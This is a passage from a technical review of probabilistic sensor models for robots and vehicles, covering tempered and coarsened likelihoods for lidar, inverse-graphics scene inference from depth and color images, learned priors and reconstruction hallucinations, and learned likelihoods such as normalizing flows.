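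However, the model can't tell a stray reading from a real change in the scene. If a pedestrian steps in front of the car, the first short reading looks like an outlier, and the filter discounts it when it matters most. A filter that tracks a possible new object alongside the old one avoids this but needs more computation. The model also gives less weight to good readings, as the beam model does. Thrun and colleagues note that the filter is less vulnerable to people who block the robot's path for a long time, but the 1.047 example shows that this protection is only partial.

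### Reducing the weight of the evidence

Thrun and colleagues offer two remedies for dependent beams. One is to use only a few, such as 8 equally spaced beams out of 360, which also saves computing time. The other is to replace p(z|x) with p(z|x)^α for some α below 1, which multiplies the log-likelihood of every reading by α. For a Gaussian with known noise, this is the same as dividing the variance by α, so raising R in a Kalman filter has the same effect.

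Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening*, derived a power that depends on the amount of data. Ordinary Bayesian inference asks how probable the exact readings are under each state. Their coarsened posterior asks how probable it is that data from the model would come close to the readings, in relative entropy (another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The allowed mismatch has an exponential prior with mean 1/α, and the result is approximately Bayes' rule with the likelihood raised to the power

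ζ = 1/(1 + n/α).

This α is a number of readings, unlike the exponent of Thrun and colleagues. The power ζ reduces n readings to an effective sample of nζ, which never exceeds α. For the lidar, α = 3²/1² = 9, so the power for 100 readings is 0.083. The reported uncertainty is then 1.04 cm, which is exactly right. The table compares the remedies, with all figures in centimeters.

| Method | Reported, 100 readings | True, 100 readings | Reported, 10,000 readings | True, 10,000 readings |
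|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard filter | 0.30 | 1.04 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Keep only 8 readings | 1.06 | 1.46 | 1.06 | 1.46 |
| Fixed power of 0.083, or noise raised to 10.4 cm | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Coarsened posterior with α = 9 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Dropping readings makes the estimate worse and still leaves it overconfident, because the 8 readings that remain share the same error. Dropping readings works better when the dependence between beams fades with distance, since widely spaced beams are then nearly independent. Raising the likelihood to a fixed power is right for only one number of readings.

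The match at α = 9 makes the method look a little better than it is, because choosing that value requires knowing that the shared error has a standard deviation of 1 cm. Miller and Dunson suggest choosing α so that the mean allowed mismatch equals the divergence that the expected corruption would cause. For a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3 cm, a shift of 1 cm causes a divergence of 1²/(2 × 3²) = 1/18, so α would be 18 and the filter would report a standard deviation of 0.77 cm. Their rule treats the shift as a rough upper limit, but a shared error with a standard deviation of 1 cm is often larger than 1 cm.

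Their demonstration tests whether a coin is fair. They chose α = 1,250 to tolerate shifts of about 0.02 in the proportion of heads, then simulated data with a true proportion of 0.51. With enough tosses, the standard posterior put nearly all its probability on the coin being unfair, while the coarsened posterior continued to favor fairness. When the true proportion was 0.56, both posteriors rejected fairness. They acknowledge that the coarsened posterior can be wider than necessary when the model is better than expected.

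Reducing the weight of every reading also discards information that the shared error doesn't affect. Suppose the wall moves 2 cm between two batches of 100 readings, and the shared error is the same in both. The error cancels in the difference between the batch averages, which is accurate to 0.42 cm, so the movement is nearly five standard deviations. With the reduced weights, the filter assigns this difference an uncertainty of 1.5 cm and may treat the movement as noise.

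Adding the shared error to the state avoids this loss. The filter then starts with a 1 cm uncertainty about the error, which it can never reduce by measuring the same wall, and it gives uncertainties of 1.04 cm for the distance and 0.42 cm for the movement. This is the best remedy when the engineer can identify the error and say how long it lasts. But De Laet and colleagues point out that the computation needed for state estimation can grow exponentially with the number of independent variables, so no filter can do this for every person, surface and map error.

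### Can the data choose the power?

Raising the likelihood to a power is the simplest form of generalized Bayes, in which the power is called the learning rate, η. At η = 1 the rule is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the posterior equals the prior. Grünwald and van Ommen proposed a way to learn η from the data in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014), and published a much revised version of the paper in 2017.

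They were responding to a failure they had found in a simple simulation. A coin toss decided whether each data point was a noisy measurement of a quantity whose true value was always zero or a point exactly at the origin. The model assumed the same noise level for every point and could fit polynomials of any degree up to 50. A flat line was the best fit, and the prior gave it substantial probability, but the posterior shifted to more complicated curves as data accumulated, and predictions got worse. When they removed the exact points, standard Bayes did well again. This is surprising because outliers usually cause this kind of trouble, and here the cause was points with no noise.

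The result limits the theory at the start of this section. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* proves that the posterior concentrates near the smallest divergence even in models with infinitely many parameters, but Grünwald and van Ommen emphasize that such theorems need much stronger conditions than theorems for correct models. They add that nobody yet knew how often the failure occurs in real data. The conditions involved are common in sensing, since a rangefinder's noise depends on distance and angle while many models use a single σ.

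Their method, SafeBayes, works as follows:

1. Choose a list of candidate values for η, starting at 1 and getting smaller.
2. For each η, go through the data in order. Before each point, compute the posterior from the earlier points with that η.
3. Draw parameters from this posterior and record how badly they predict the next point on average, measured by −log p.
4. Add up these losses and pick the η with the smallest total.

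With 100 data points, the method chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted well. Choosing η by the usual Bayesian criterion didn't work, because that criterion scores the average prediction of many curves, which can be good even when every individual curve is bad.

SafeBayes would not help the lidar with the shared error. All the readings contain the same error, so each new one agrees with the earlier ones, and the method would choose η = 1 and return 0.3 cm. Any method that uses only these 100 readings has the same limitation. The 1 cm figure has to come from another source, such as calibration against a reference or tests on several walls.

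### Noise chosen for robustness

*ShelfAware* (Agrawal, Brawer et al., 2025) is a recent example of very large assumed noise. The system locates a shopping cart or a person in a store by combining the layout of the shelves with the kinds of products a camera sees. For the layout, it applies the four-part beam model to distances from a depth camera, with a maximum range of 6.0 m and a σ_hit of 2.0.

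The paper doesn't state a unit for the 2.0. If it is meters, like the range, one beam gives the correct position a likelihood less than 10% higher than that of a position that puts the shelf 0.7 m too near or too far. With a σ of 5 cm, the likelihood would be several hundred times higher. The paper reports no measurement or reason for the 2.0. Agrawal and colleagues describe the mixture weights as "empirically tuned", and they multiply the beams as if independent. The value is most likely large to keep many doubtful beams from overwhelming the other evidence, although it might also be one that happened to work.

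In a mock store, the system found its position in 97% of 100 trials, compared with 15% for a version without the product information. In a real grocery store, it succeeded in 62% of trials and kept track of its position in 40%. Success meant an error below 0.7 m and 45°. In a separate test, Agrawal and colleagues gave the system perfect product information and switched off the depth model, and success in the real store rose to 98%. They found that adding depth made the results worse in that case, because many aisles have the same shape.

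These trials show that the position estimates are useful, but they don't test the sensor model or whether the filter's stated uncertainty matches its errors. The sensor model implies that about a third of all hits miss the true distance by more than 2 m, which a few minutes of recorded depth data would probably refute.

### Whether an inflated model still counts as validated

An inflated likelihood is deliberately wrong, so it can't serve as a description of the sensor. As with the likelihood field, engineers can validate only the filter as a whole, under the conditions they test. The lidar filter with 10.4 cm of assumed noise would pass validation at 100 readings per estimate. After an upgrade to a lidar that takes 10,000 readings per estimate, it would report an error of 0.10 cm when the true error was 1.00 cm, even if the new lidar were as accurate as the old one. Inflation also makes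 faults harder to notice, because a single reading that is 10 cm off falls within the assumed noise.

Assuming more noise can make a system less cautious. If an engineer raised the obstacle detector's likelihood to the power 0.083, an alarm would multiply the odds of an obstacle by 1.4 instead of 47.5. The probability would rise from 1% to only 1.4%, and the car would probably keep driving, because such weak evidence barely changes a prior that favors a clear road.

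Lecture notes from the University of Washington advise engineers to anticipate specific types of failure and add randomness to account for them. Inflation chosen this way is easier to defend than a single large σ. An engineer can record the measured noise of 3 cm, the shared error of 1 cm, the evidence for each, and the rule that combines them. An assessor can then see what to update when the sensor changes.

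## Inferring a scene from camera images

A laser beam returns a single distance, and an engineer can specify by hand how likely each distance is. A camera returns millions of numbers at once, each of which depends on the shapes, surfaces and lights in front of the lens. One way to build a sensor model for images is to use a renderer, a computer graphics program that takes a description of a scene (the state) and computes the image a camera would record (the reading). Analysis by synthesis, also known as inverse graphics, infers the scene by searching for descriptions whose rendered images match the real one. *Thinking in Blender* (2026) traces the idea back to Roberts's "Blocks World" of 1963.

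The procedure is a loop:

1. Propose a scene, such as a list of objects with their positions and orientations.
2. Render the image that this scene would produce.
3. Score the real image with a likelihood, which usually treats the rendered image as the average reading and allows some noise around it.
4. Change the scene, keep or reject the change depending on the scores and the prior, and repeat.

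With a suitable rule in step 4, the loop produces a collection of complete scenes in which more probable scenes appear more often.

### Distorted letters and road lanes

*Approximate Bayesian Image Interpretation using Generative Probabilistic Graphics Programs* (Mansinghka, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2013) describes two such models, each written in under 20 lines of code. One reads CAPTCHAs, the distorted characters that websites use to block automated visitors. A scene contains up to ten characters, each present with probability 0.5 and with a random identity, position, size and rotation. The renderer draws and blurs them, and the likelihood treats each observed pixel as the rendered value plus independent Gaussian noise.

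To search, the program picks one variable at random, draws a new value from its prior and renders the scene again. Under the Metropolis–Hastings rule, it keeps the change with probability

min(1, p(image|new scene) / p(image|old scene)).

The prior doesn't appear in this formula because the new value was drawn from it, and the two effects cancel.

The search got stuck when the renderer drew sharp letters. A sharp letter placed slightly beside the real one hardly overlaps with it, so moving it a little closer barely improves the score. Blurred letters overlap from farther away. Mansinghka and colleagues therefore made the blur and noise level unknown variables that the search adjusts along with the scene. Newly proposed letters often stayed blurred until the search had located and identified them. On more than 40 CAPTCHAs, the program detected 70.6% of the characters. The researchers also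 ran Tesseract, a text-recognition program, to show how hard the images were, and it detected 37.7%.

The other program finds the road in a photograph taken from a car. Its renderer assigns each pixel to one of four regions (left of the road, right of the road, road surface or lane) instead of computing the pixel's color, and the likelihood depends on how often each of 20 colors occurred in that region of a training photograph. With the best single training photograph, accuracy on 80 test frames was 64.56%, below the 68.31% of an existing lane detector. It rose to 74.60% when the program could choose among color statistics from ten photographs. Both versions used the same road geometry, so the whole improvement came from how the program modeled color.

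### Depth images in place of color images

Later systems mostly kept color out of the likelihood and used depth cameras, which measure a distance at every pixel. A depth image depends on the shapes and positions of objects, and much less on their color or the lighting.

Gothoskar, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2021), in *3DP3*, infer the positions and orientations of household objects. Their program renders a depth image of a proposed scene and turns it into K points in space, ỹ₁ to ỹ_K. The likelihood of the observed points y_i is

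p(Y|scene) = Π_i [C/B + (1 − C)/K × Σ_j u(y_i − ỹ_j)].

Here u is a density that is uniform inside a ball of radius r and zero outside it, B is the volume of the scene, and C is the share of stray points, which can lie anywhere. This model resembles a beam model with only the hit and random parts. It uses a uniform ball instead of the usual Gaussian because that makes the calculation about ten times faster.

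Suppose r is 0.5 cm, the scene fills 1 m³, C is 0.1, and 10 of 10,000 rendered points lie within reach of an observed point. The density of that point is then about 17,000 times what it would be with no rendered point nearby, a difference of 9.8 nats (units of natural logarithm). A point far from every rendered surface therefore lowers the scene's log-likelihood by about 10 nats whether it is off by 2 cm or 2 m, whereas a Gaussian penalty would keep growing with distance.

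The prior reflects the fact that objects often rest flat on one another. Inference has three stages:

1. A neural network or the user supplies the types of objects in the image. Only this stage and the next can use color.
2. The program searches for good starting positions, optionally beginning with the estimates of a neural network.
3. It then makes random changes under the Metropolis–Hastings rule. Some move or turn an object, and others change which object rests on which.

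Gothoskar and colleagues tested the system on YCB-Video, a set of real images of 21 household objects, and started it from the estimates of the neural network DenseFusion. For five of the objects, the table gives the share of images in which the average error was below 0.5 cm.

| Object | Full system | Without resting contacts | DenseFusion alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 93% | 87% | 50% |
| Scissors | 75% | 69% | 20% |
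| Extra-large clamp | 33% | 27% | 12% |
| Tuna can | 81% | 80% | 91% |
| Coffee can | 74% | 79% | 84% |

The full system beat DenseFusion on 17 of the 21 objects, tied on one and lost on three, but ran about 20 times slower. The gain was mainly in precision, since the two were almost equal on most objects with a tolerance of 2 cm. On 2,000 synthetic images with unfamiliar viewpoints, the system placed a single soup can within 0.5 cm in 88% of cases and DenseFusion in 18%. When another object partly hid a sugar box, both nearly always failed, with success rates of 2% and 6%.

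*Bayes3D* (Gothoskar, Ghavami et al., 2023) made the approach much faster. Its likelihood again uses Gaussian noise plus uniform outliers, but the noise level and the share of outliers are now inferred too. The algorithm is sequential Monte Carlo, which is related to the particle filter. It first explains the image with a single object and treats most of the other points as outliers. Then it adds objects one at a time, and the share of outliers falls. To place an object, it divides the possible positions into coarse cells, scores each one, picks a cell with probability proportional to its score and divides that cell again. A graphics processor renders and scores 2,048 candidate scenes at once.

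The experiments tested the system's uncertainty as well as its estimates. When a mug's handle was out of view, the system correctly reported a range of possible orientations. A neural network needed about 7 million parameters to match it, or 27.9 MB against the system's 16 KB. The researchers trained this plain convolutional network from scratch, so the comparison doesn't extend to today's large pretrained vision models. In another test, they fixed the noise level at a low value and gave the system noisy images of 19 objects. It confused the objects more often than when it could infer the noise, as expected from a likelihood with tails that are too thin.

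In synthetic video, Bayes3D tracked a camera moving around one known object at more than 100 frames a second, with position errors of 0.1 to 0.7 cm. The depth images were only 25 × 25 pixels, and at 200 × 200 pixels the rate fell to about 14 frames a second. The model assumes that all objects stand on a table and that none are stacked.

### Following moving objects

Gothoskar's doctoral thesis, *Scaling 3D Scene Perception via Probabilistic Programming* (2025), follows 3DP3 and Bayes3D with a system named Gen3D, which models matter in 3D at several levels of detail and tracks it in real time. Gothoskar describes the tracking as competitive with vision transformers and with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of colored blobs. He attributes the difficulty of 3D perception partly to variation in lighting, color, viewpoint, cameras and object appearance, and partly to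 approximations in the models.

*GenMatter* (Li, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) starts from ordinary color video. Neural networks estimate the depth and motion at each pixel, which turns the pixel into a point in space with a velocity. For natural video, another network adds a numerical description of appearance. The generative model scores these points instead of the pixels. In this model, clusters move roughly as rigid bodies, each cluster contains particles (small blobs of matter) that can deviate a little from its motion, and the points scatter around the particles with Gaussian noise.

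Inference uses blocked Gibbs sampling. The program draws new values for one level at a time while holding the others fixed, starting with the assignment of points to particles and continuing up to the motion of the clusters. Li and colleagues ran three kinds of test:

- **Moving dots.** 150 people watched fields of dots and judged whether two marked dots belonged to the same object. The model's answers agreed with the pattern of human answers across 27 videos, including the videos that misled most people (r² = 0.86). Without clusters the figure was at most 0.41, and a neural segmentation method scored 0.04.
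- **Camouflage.** In 140 short videos, an object rotates in front of a background with the same texture. The score was the overlap between the predicted and the true region, divided by the area they cover together. GenMatter averaged 0.72, and two neural methods 0.67 and 0.26.
- **Natural video.** On a standard tracking benchmark, a similar overlap score was 0.79 for GenMatter and 0.78 for CoTracker3, a neural tracker. The difference is far smaller than the uncertainty of either figure. Without depth as an input, GenMatter's score fell to 0.69.

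The system processed 0.8 frames a second at full resolution and 9.8 when it used only one point in 128, with no significant loss of accuracy. It often loses objects that disappear completely behind others. It tracks well in natural video, but it keeps only one sample from the posterior there, so it gives no estimate of its uncertainty.

GenMatter's likelihood applies to the outputs of other networks, which can make errors that its Gaussian noise doesn't cover. *The 3D Mirage* (2025) tested six networks that estimate depth from a single image, using optical illusions and tightly cropped views of flat surfaces. All six produced raised or sunken shapes that weren't there. GenMatter would treat such shapes as measured points and infer matter from them.

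### Why color is hard to score

A depth likelihood needs only the geometry of the scene. To predict a pixel's color, a renderer also needs the position and strength of every light, the material of every visible surface, the shadows and reflections between surfaces, and the camera's exposure. The state a vehicle uses to drive, such as the positions of other cars, includes almost none of these. A sensor model conditioned only on that state has to average over them as nuisance variables, just as a lidar's miss rate averages over surface types, but with far more combinations.

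Suppose there are 10 lighting directions, 10 exposures, and 20 surfaces with 10 possible materials each. This gives 10²² combinations for one arrangement of the objects. At 2,048 renderings per batch and 100 batches a second, averaging over them would take more than a billion years. A search doesn't have to try every combination, but it has to find the very few that reproduce the image.

Even simple pictures have many nuisance variables. In *Bayesian Inverse Graphics for Few-Shot Concept Learning*, Arriaga, Guo and colleagues (2024) fitted about 120,000 parameters to match rendered images to synthetic color images of spheres, cubes and cylinders on a floor. Nearly all of these parameters described the floor's pattern. Their renderer still could not reproduce soft shadows and some reflections, so they compared the images using neural network features instead of pixel by pixel. In *3D Neural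 Embedding Likelihood*, Zhou, Gothoskar and colleagues (2023) also replaced direct color comparison with learned features, which they combined with depth. In *RGB-D Likelihood for 3D Inverse Graphics*, Gothoskar (2023) calls modeling the gap between 3D graphics and real data a central challenge of the approach.

Different scenes can produce the same image, and better rendering would not change this. A gray card that reflects 20% of the light in sunshine looks the same as a white card that reflects 80% in shade a quarter as bright. A car 1.8 m wide at a distance of 20 m fills the same part of the image as a model 18 cm wide at 2 m. The two scenes in each pair have the same likelihood, so the image cannot help distinguish them.

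### A million independent pixels

The usual likelihood for a color image gives each pixel independent Gaussian noise. For a pixel that collects 10,000 electrons, the standard deviation of the noise is about 1% of the signal, so an error of 0.1 standard deviations changes the brightness by one part in a thousand, too little to notice on a screen. An error of d standard deviations lowers the log-likelihood by d²/2 on average, which is 0.005 nats per pixel here and 5,000 nats over a million pixels.

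A photograph shows a road with a distant pedestrian, who covers 300 pixels and differs from the background by three standard deviations of the pixel noise. Candidate scene A includes the pedestrian but renders the whole image 0.1% too bright, which lowers its log-likelihood by 5,000 nats. Candidate B has the right brightness but no pedestrian, which lowers its log-likelihood by 300 × 3²/2 = 1,350 nats. B is therefore ahead by 3,650 nats, and the model gives odds of e³⁶⁵⁰ to 1 against the pedestrian.

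If both candidates had the same brightness error, most of the penalty for it would cancel when they were compared. A third candidate with the pedestrian and the right brightness would score higher than both, but the search has to find it. The Metropolis–Hastings rule would practically never accept a change that adds the pedestrian and also shifts the brightness by 0.1%.

Increasing the assumed noise, as one might to fix an overconfident filter, doesn't help here. Assuming ten times more noise divides both penalties by 100, so B's is still lower. Treating the brightness as an unknown variable and averaging over it does help. If its prior has a standard deviation equal to the noise of one pixel, the average has an exact formula, and not knowing the brightness adds a penalty of ½ ln(1 + 10⁶), or about 7 nats.

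| Likelihood | Cost of A: pedestrian, wrong brightness | Cost of B: no pedestrian, right brightness |
|---|---|---|
| True noise, brightness fixed in each candidate | 5,000 | 1,350 |
| Ten times the noise, brightness fixed | 50 | 13.5 |
| True noise, brightness averaged out | 7 | 1,357 |

Brightness is easy to model because a single number describes it and the average over its possible values has a formula. Leaving out a faint gradient across the sky or a soft shadow can lower the log-likelihood just as much, and each needs its own variables and prior. If a modeler forgets one, the search will recover those thousands of nats by distorting whatever it can adjust, perhaps the tilt of the road, with no warning that anything is missing.

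Le, Sountsov and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Inverse Graphics via Probabilistic Inference*, use this kind of likelihood, with independent Gaussian noise for every pixel in each of three color channels. For a million-pixel image, the same brightness error would then lower the log-likelihood by 15,000 nats. To address this, they add flexible nuisance variables and rely on a strong prior for the scene.

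### Learning the prior from examples

When two scenes explain an image equally well, the prior determines which one is more probable. A uniform prior over positions on a table is enough for Bayes3D, but a prior for a whole street scene would have to assign a probability to every combination of shapes, materials and lights. That is too complicated to write by hand, so recent systems learn the prior from data.

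Le and colleagues want to recover an object from a single image partly corrupted by rain, snow or fog. They represent each scene as a neural radiance field, a network that gives the color and density at each point in space, and train the scene prior only on clean images. Another radiance field represents the corruption. They place a uniform prior on its parameters, so they don't have to specify in advance what the corruption looks like.

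This freedom causes a problem if the program looks for the single most probable answer. The corruption can become a billboard directly in front of the camera that shows the observed image. The image is then explained perfectly whatever is behind the billboard, so the scene can take its most probable form under the prior. Le and colleagues prove that the most probable answer always has a scene with the highest prior probability, regardless of the image. In their toy example, the scene is one pixel with a prior centered on a brightness of 0.2, behind a semi-transparent speck of unknown color. The camera measures 0.5. The most probable answer is an opaque speck of brightness 0.5 in front of a scene of brightness 0.2, so the measurement has no influence on the inferred scene.

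Sampling the whole posterior avoids this. Very few corruptions hide the scene and reproduce the image exactly, but a great many partly transparent ones fit the image well enough when combined with the right scene. In the toy example, the posterior for the scene shifts toward 0.5. On images with several kinds of corruption, this method estimated depth better than purpose-built networks and better than versions that computed only a single best answer.

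However, both versions of the computation are only approximate. One gives each unknown its own Gaussian, which can't represent two separate possibilities. The other uses a diffusion model, a network that generates examples by removing noise step by step, as the prior. Le and colleagues state that its sampler does not converge to the true posterior.

Haider and Rosenbaum (2026), in *Predicting 3D structure by latent posterior sampling*, also combine a diffusion prior with an explicit likelihood. They compress each scene in collections of cars and chairs into 1,024 numbers and train the prior on these descriptions. To infer a scene, the program starts from random noise and alternates between using the prior to move the description toward a typical car or chair and using the likelihood to move it toward a description whose rendered image matches the observed one. The log-likelihood is −s times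 the squared difference between the rendered and observed images. The factor s represents the assumed image noise and sets how much weight the image gets relative to the prior.

The same trained prior works with one image, several images, a few scattered pixels or depth readings, because only the likelihood changes. Samples based on a clear view of a chair were nearly identical, while those based on a poor view had different legs, armrests and backrests. Samples based on only 5% of the values in one depth image matched in shape and differed only in color, another sign that depth determines geometry much more directly than color images do.

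*Integrating Learned Priors through Prior-Space Reparameterization for Physically Based Inverse Rendering* (2026) adds learned priors to methods that recover materials and lighting with a physical model of light. *3D-Belief* (2026) trains a diffusion model to generate a complete scene of 3D Gaussians from the available views. Such a network combines the prior and the sensor model, so engineers have to retrain it to change the camera model, which the method of Haider and Rosenbaum doesn't require.

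### What the camera did not record

A learned prior supplies realistic detail for whatever the image leaves open. *FixAnything* (2026), which uses a video-generating model to clean up rendered views, defines hallucination as content the model has to invent because the input views don't show it. On this definition, hallucination is useful until it contradicts an observation. That is reasonable for making a film, but for a vehicle, an invented stretch of empty pavement behind a parked van is dangerous even though it contradicts no observation.

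*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) describes earlier work on medical-style tomography that splits the error of a reconstruction into two parts, one that would change the measurement and one, in the null space, that would not. The area behind the van is in the null space of the photograph, so the posterior probability that a child is standing there comes entirely from the prior, that is, from how often children stood behind vans in the training data and whether the network learned that frequency.

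A common way to find invented content is to generate several reconstructions and see where they differ. *FixAnything* did this with five random seeds on scenes with six input views. Accuracy averaged 25.7 decibels on the quarter of the pixels where the five reconstructions agreed best, or a typical error of about 5% of the brightness range. On the quarter where they agreed least, it averaged 14.4 decibels, or about 19%. Disagreement is therefore a useful sign of error, at least on data of that kind.

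But a small set of samples will usually miss possibilities to which the model gives little probability. Haider and Rosenbaum compute their uncertainty maps from ten samples. If the prior puts a child behind one van in a thousand, ten samples will contain no child 99% of the time, and the map will not reflect that possibility. A planner would have to estimate the probability of a child directly, with thousands of samples or a calculation aimed at that event. Even then, the estimate would be only as good as the prior is for rare cases. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* warns that, without guarantees against unrealistic samples, such estimates may present hallucinations as high-confidence features.

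*Can These Views Be One Scene?* (2026) fed pure random noise to networks that reconstruct 3D geometry from several images. Each network returned a characteristic shape that hardly changed with the noise or the number of images. One consistently produced something like a canopy. Comparing runs would therefore have shown almost no uncertainty, although the images contained no scene. Given two unrelated views, the networks could find false matches between them and merge them into one object, and the result then scored nearly perfectly on a standard consistency measure.

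Errors in the inferred scene carry over to later predictions. According to *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026), a learned world model shown an unfamiliar maze may reconstruct the agent and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from its training data. It then predicts what will happen in the wrong maze.

### Checking the scene against the image

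An explicit scene still allows checks that a label doesn't. A program can test whether two inferred objects occupy the same space, an error that 3DP3 doesn't rule out. A person can view the scene from another angle. *Thinking in Blender* uses vision-language models to write the scene as a program for graphics software, which a person could open and edit, and then to check it by rendering. Above all, one can subtract the rendered image from the real one and examine the residual.

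Even the undetected red cars that worried Jha and colleagues would affect the pixels or depth points. If an object outside Bayes3D's library supplies 400 of 10,000 depth points, the inferred share of outliers should be about 4 percentage points higher than normal, and those points will lie close together. An engineer can measure what is normal for the sensor and then set an alarm for such a cluster of extra outliers.

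The residual's usefulness depends on how rigid the model is. The billboard proof assumes that, for any image, some corruption can reproduce it exactly, so the residual can always be zero. A model with 1,024 numbers per scene can't reproduce every image, so a strange object should leave a visible difference. But its reconstructions of ordinary scenes also have errors. Haider and Rosenbaum report an accuracy of 26.9 decibels on scenes outside the training set, which corresponds to a typical error of about 4.5% of the brightness range. A residual check therefore can't detect an object that differs from its background by much less than this, unless the object covers many pixels. In GenMatter, the residual compares the model with the outputs of the depth and motion networks, so a false bump in the depth estimate would leave almost no residual.

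A small residual also doesn't confirm the details that a reconstruction adds. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) distinguishes visible artifacts from plausible but false details. It notes that agreement with the measurement doesn't directly test for these false details, so it compares reconstructions with the true image, which isn't available to a vehicle on the road.

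A system that infers a scene from images can also get another view. *Matisse* (2026) uses a generative model's different plausible completions of a scene to estimate how much further observations would improve a reconstruction. Each completion also predicts what a camera would record from a new position, and a photograph taken there can show that the prediction is wrong. A car gets new viewpoints as it drives, but it can't check what is behind a parked van until the van no longer blocks its view, and by then it may be too late to brake.

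## Learned likelihoods and what can still be checked

Engineers can write a beam formula or a renderer only if they know how the readings arise. Nobody knows this in enough detail for radar in a cluttered room or a camera in fog, so engineers fit part or all of p(z|x) to recorded data. A reviewer can judge less by reading the model as more of it is fitted.

### Fitted numbers and learned corrections

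In the most transparent designs, a person writes the formula and the data set only a few numbers. The beam model is one example. Lee, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs*, do the same for a detector on a search-and-rescue robot. They give the probability of detecting a victim at distance d as Φ(a + bd), where Φ is the cumulative Gaussian distribution. A second curve of this kind gives the false-alarm probability, so a reviewer has four numbers to check. They chose this curve because its average over an uncertain distance has an exact formula. If the distance has mean d̂ and standard deviation s, the average is

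Φ((a + b d̂) / √(1 + b²s²)).

With a = 2 and b = −0.05 per meter, the robot detects a victim 20 m away 84% of the time, or 81% if that distance is uncertain by 10 m. Detection depends only on distance in this model, so a reviewer should ask about smoke, darkness and anything else that affects the detector.

The next step is to keep a physical prediction and train a network to add what the physics leaves out. According to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), simulated sensors typically omit effects such as lens flare, stray depth pixels, GPS reflections and drift in inertial sensors. *HybridSim* (2026) describes a simulator for radar that observes people indoors. It computes the direct echo from the body with a physical model and learns the indirect echoes from the surroundings. It works for people not in the training data, but its learned part needs further tuning in each new room.

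A reviewer can switch off the learned part to see how much it contributes, and the designer can limit its effect. If the network can shift a predicted range by at most 10 cm, flawed training data cannot make the predicted range to a wall differ from the physics-based value by 5 m. But the limit also prevents the network from modeling ghost echoes from guardrails, which are the kind of effect it was supposed to learn.

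### Scores in place of probabilities

Some learned models compare readings instead of predicting them. In *Learning an Overlap-based Observation Model for 3D LiDAR Localization*, Chen, Läbe and colleagues (2021) trained a network to estimate the overlap of two lidar scans, the share of points visible in both. They covered a city map with a 20 cm grid, rendered a virtual scan at each grid point, and used the network's estimate of the overlap between the virtual and real scans directly as the likelihood of that position.

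They tested this in a particle filter on drives through the same streets in different seasons. The map came from February 2020, and the test drives came from September and November 2019. They mainly compared it with the beam-end model, also called the likelihood field.

| Test drive | Position error, learned overlap | Position error, beam-end model |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 0.81 m | 0.92 m |
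| November 2019 | 0.88 m | 0.67 m |

Neither model is clearly more accurate, and the averages include only the runs in which the filter found the car. But the learned model needed fewer particles to find the car, because it gives a good score even to particles that are only near the right place. With 100,000 particles, it was the only model that succeeded in every run.

However, an overlap is not a probability, because its total over all possible scans can vary from place to place. If the network's scores add up to 1.5 times as much in an open square as in a narrow street, each scan favors the square by an extra factor of 1.5, whatever the lidar returns. After 20 scans, the combined factor is more than 3,000. The likelihood field has the same defect when beams graze a wall, but a reviewer can find it there by reading its formula.

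The approach remains popular. *RadGeoLoc* (2026) compares radar sweeps with satellite images and uses the scores as likelihoods. *Transformer-based Monte Carlo Localization in Construction Meshes* (2026) turns the output of a place-recognition network into particle weights. *Particle Filtering with Generative Trajectory Models for State Estimation and Control* (2026) scores each particle by the similarity between learned descriptions of the expected and actual readings. It also includes a control that shuffles the scores randomly among the particles. If a filter does equally well with shuffled scores, it is getting no useful information from the sensor. The control doesn't test whether the scores shift the probabilities by the right amount.

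### Densities from a neural network

*Conditional Measurement Density Estimation in Sequential Monte Carlo via Normalizing Flow* (2022) proposed replacing such scores with a normalizing flow, a network that turns Gaussian noise ε into a reading z by a reversible calculation that depends on the state x. To find the density of a reading, one runs the calculation backward to get ε and corrects for how much the network stretches distances there:

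p(z|x) = φ(ε) × |dε/dz|

Here φ is the standard Gaussian density. If a range reading corresponds to ε = 0.5, and the network stretches one unit of noise to 0.03 m at that point, the density is 0.352/0.03, or 11.7 per meter. For readings with many components, the determinant of a matrix of derivatives replaces the single derivative. Engineers train the flow on pairs of states and readings by maximizing the average log p(z|x), a method called neural likelihood estimation. It assumes that the pairs are representative and that the recorded states are accurate.

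A flow can in principle represent noise of almost any shape, but training may not recover the true shape. Zhang and Mikelsons (2026), in *NormFlowSDE*, added artificial noise to the states of two simulated systems and two sets of robot recordings. About 70% of the errors came from a narrow Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5σ, and the rest from two wider ones centered 2.5σ to either side. They trained four particle filters, each with its own flow as the sensor model. On data from a real robot arm, all four flows learned a single Gaussian with the right variance instead of the three-part mixture.

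The overlap between that Gaussian and the true noise is 0.67, so the total variation distance is 0.33, whereas the safety budget worked out earlier allowed 3 × 10⁻¹². The Gaussian assigns a perfect reading less than half its true density and a 7σ error about one-fifteenth of its true density. Zhang and Mikelsons don't explain why the flows failed. Their flows may consist of layers that only scale and shift one part of the reading by amounts that depend on the other parts. Since the noise in each part was independent, the other parts would have given these layers little useful information.

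On a simulated pendulum, a particle filter with the true dynamics and the exact noise distribution had an error of 0.041. Kalman-type filters with the true dynamics and a Gaussian noise model had an error of 0.058, and the best learned filter had an error of 0.065. About 70% of the gap between the best learned filter and the ideal one therefore comes from the Gaussian noise model.

Zhang and Mikelsons also trained direct estimators, which learn to update the state from recent readings and have no separate sensor model. The table compares them with the most accurate learned particle filter on each dataset. Coverage is how often the 90% intervals contained the true value.

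| Dataset | Particle filter, error | Particle filter, coverage | Direct estimator, error | Direct estimator, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (simulated) | 0.065 | 86% | 0.074 | 92% |
| Lorenz-96, a chaotic system (simulated) | 0.156 | 92% | 0.273 | 91% |
| ALOHA, two-armed peg insertion (simulated robot) | 0.071 | 87% | 0.052 | 91% |
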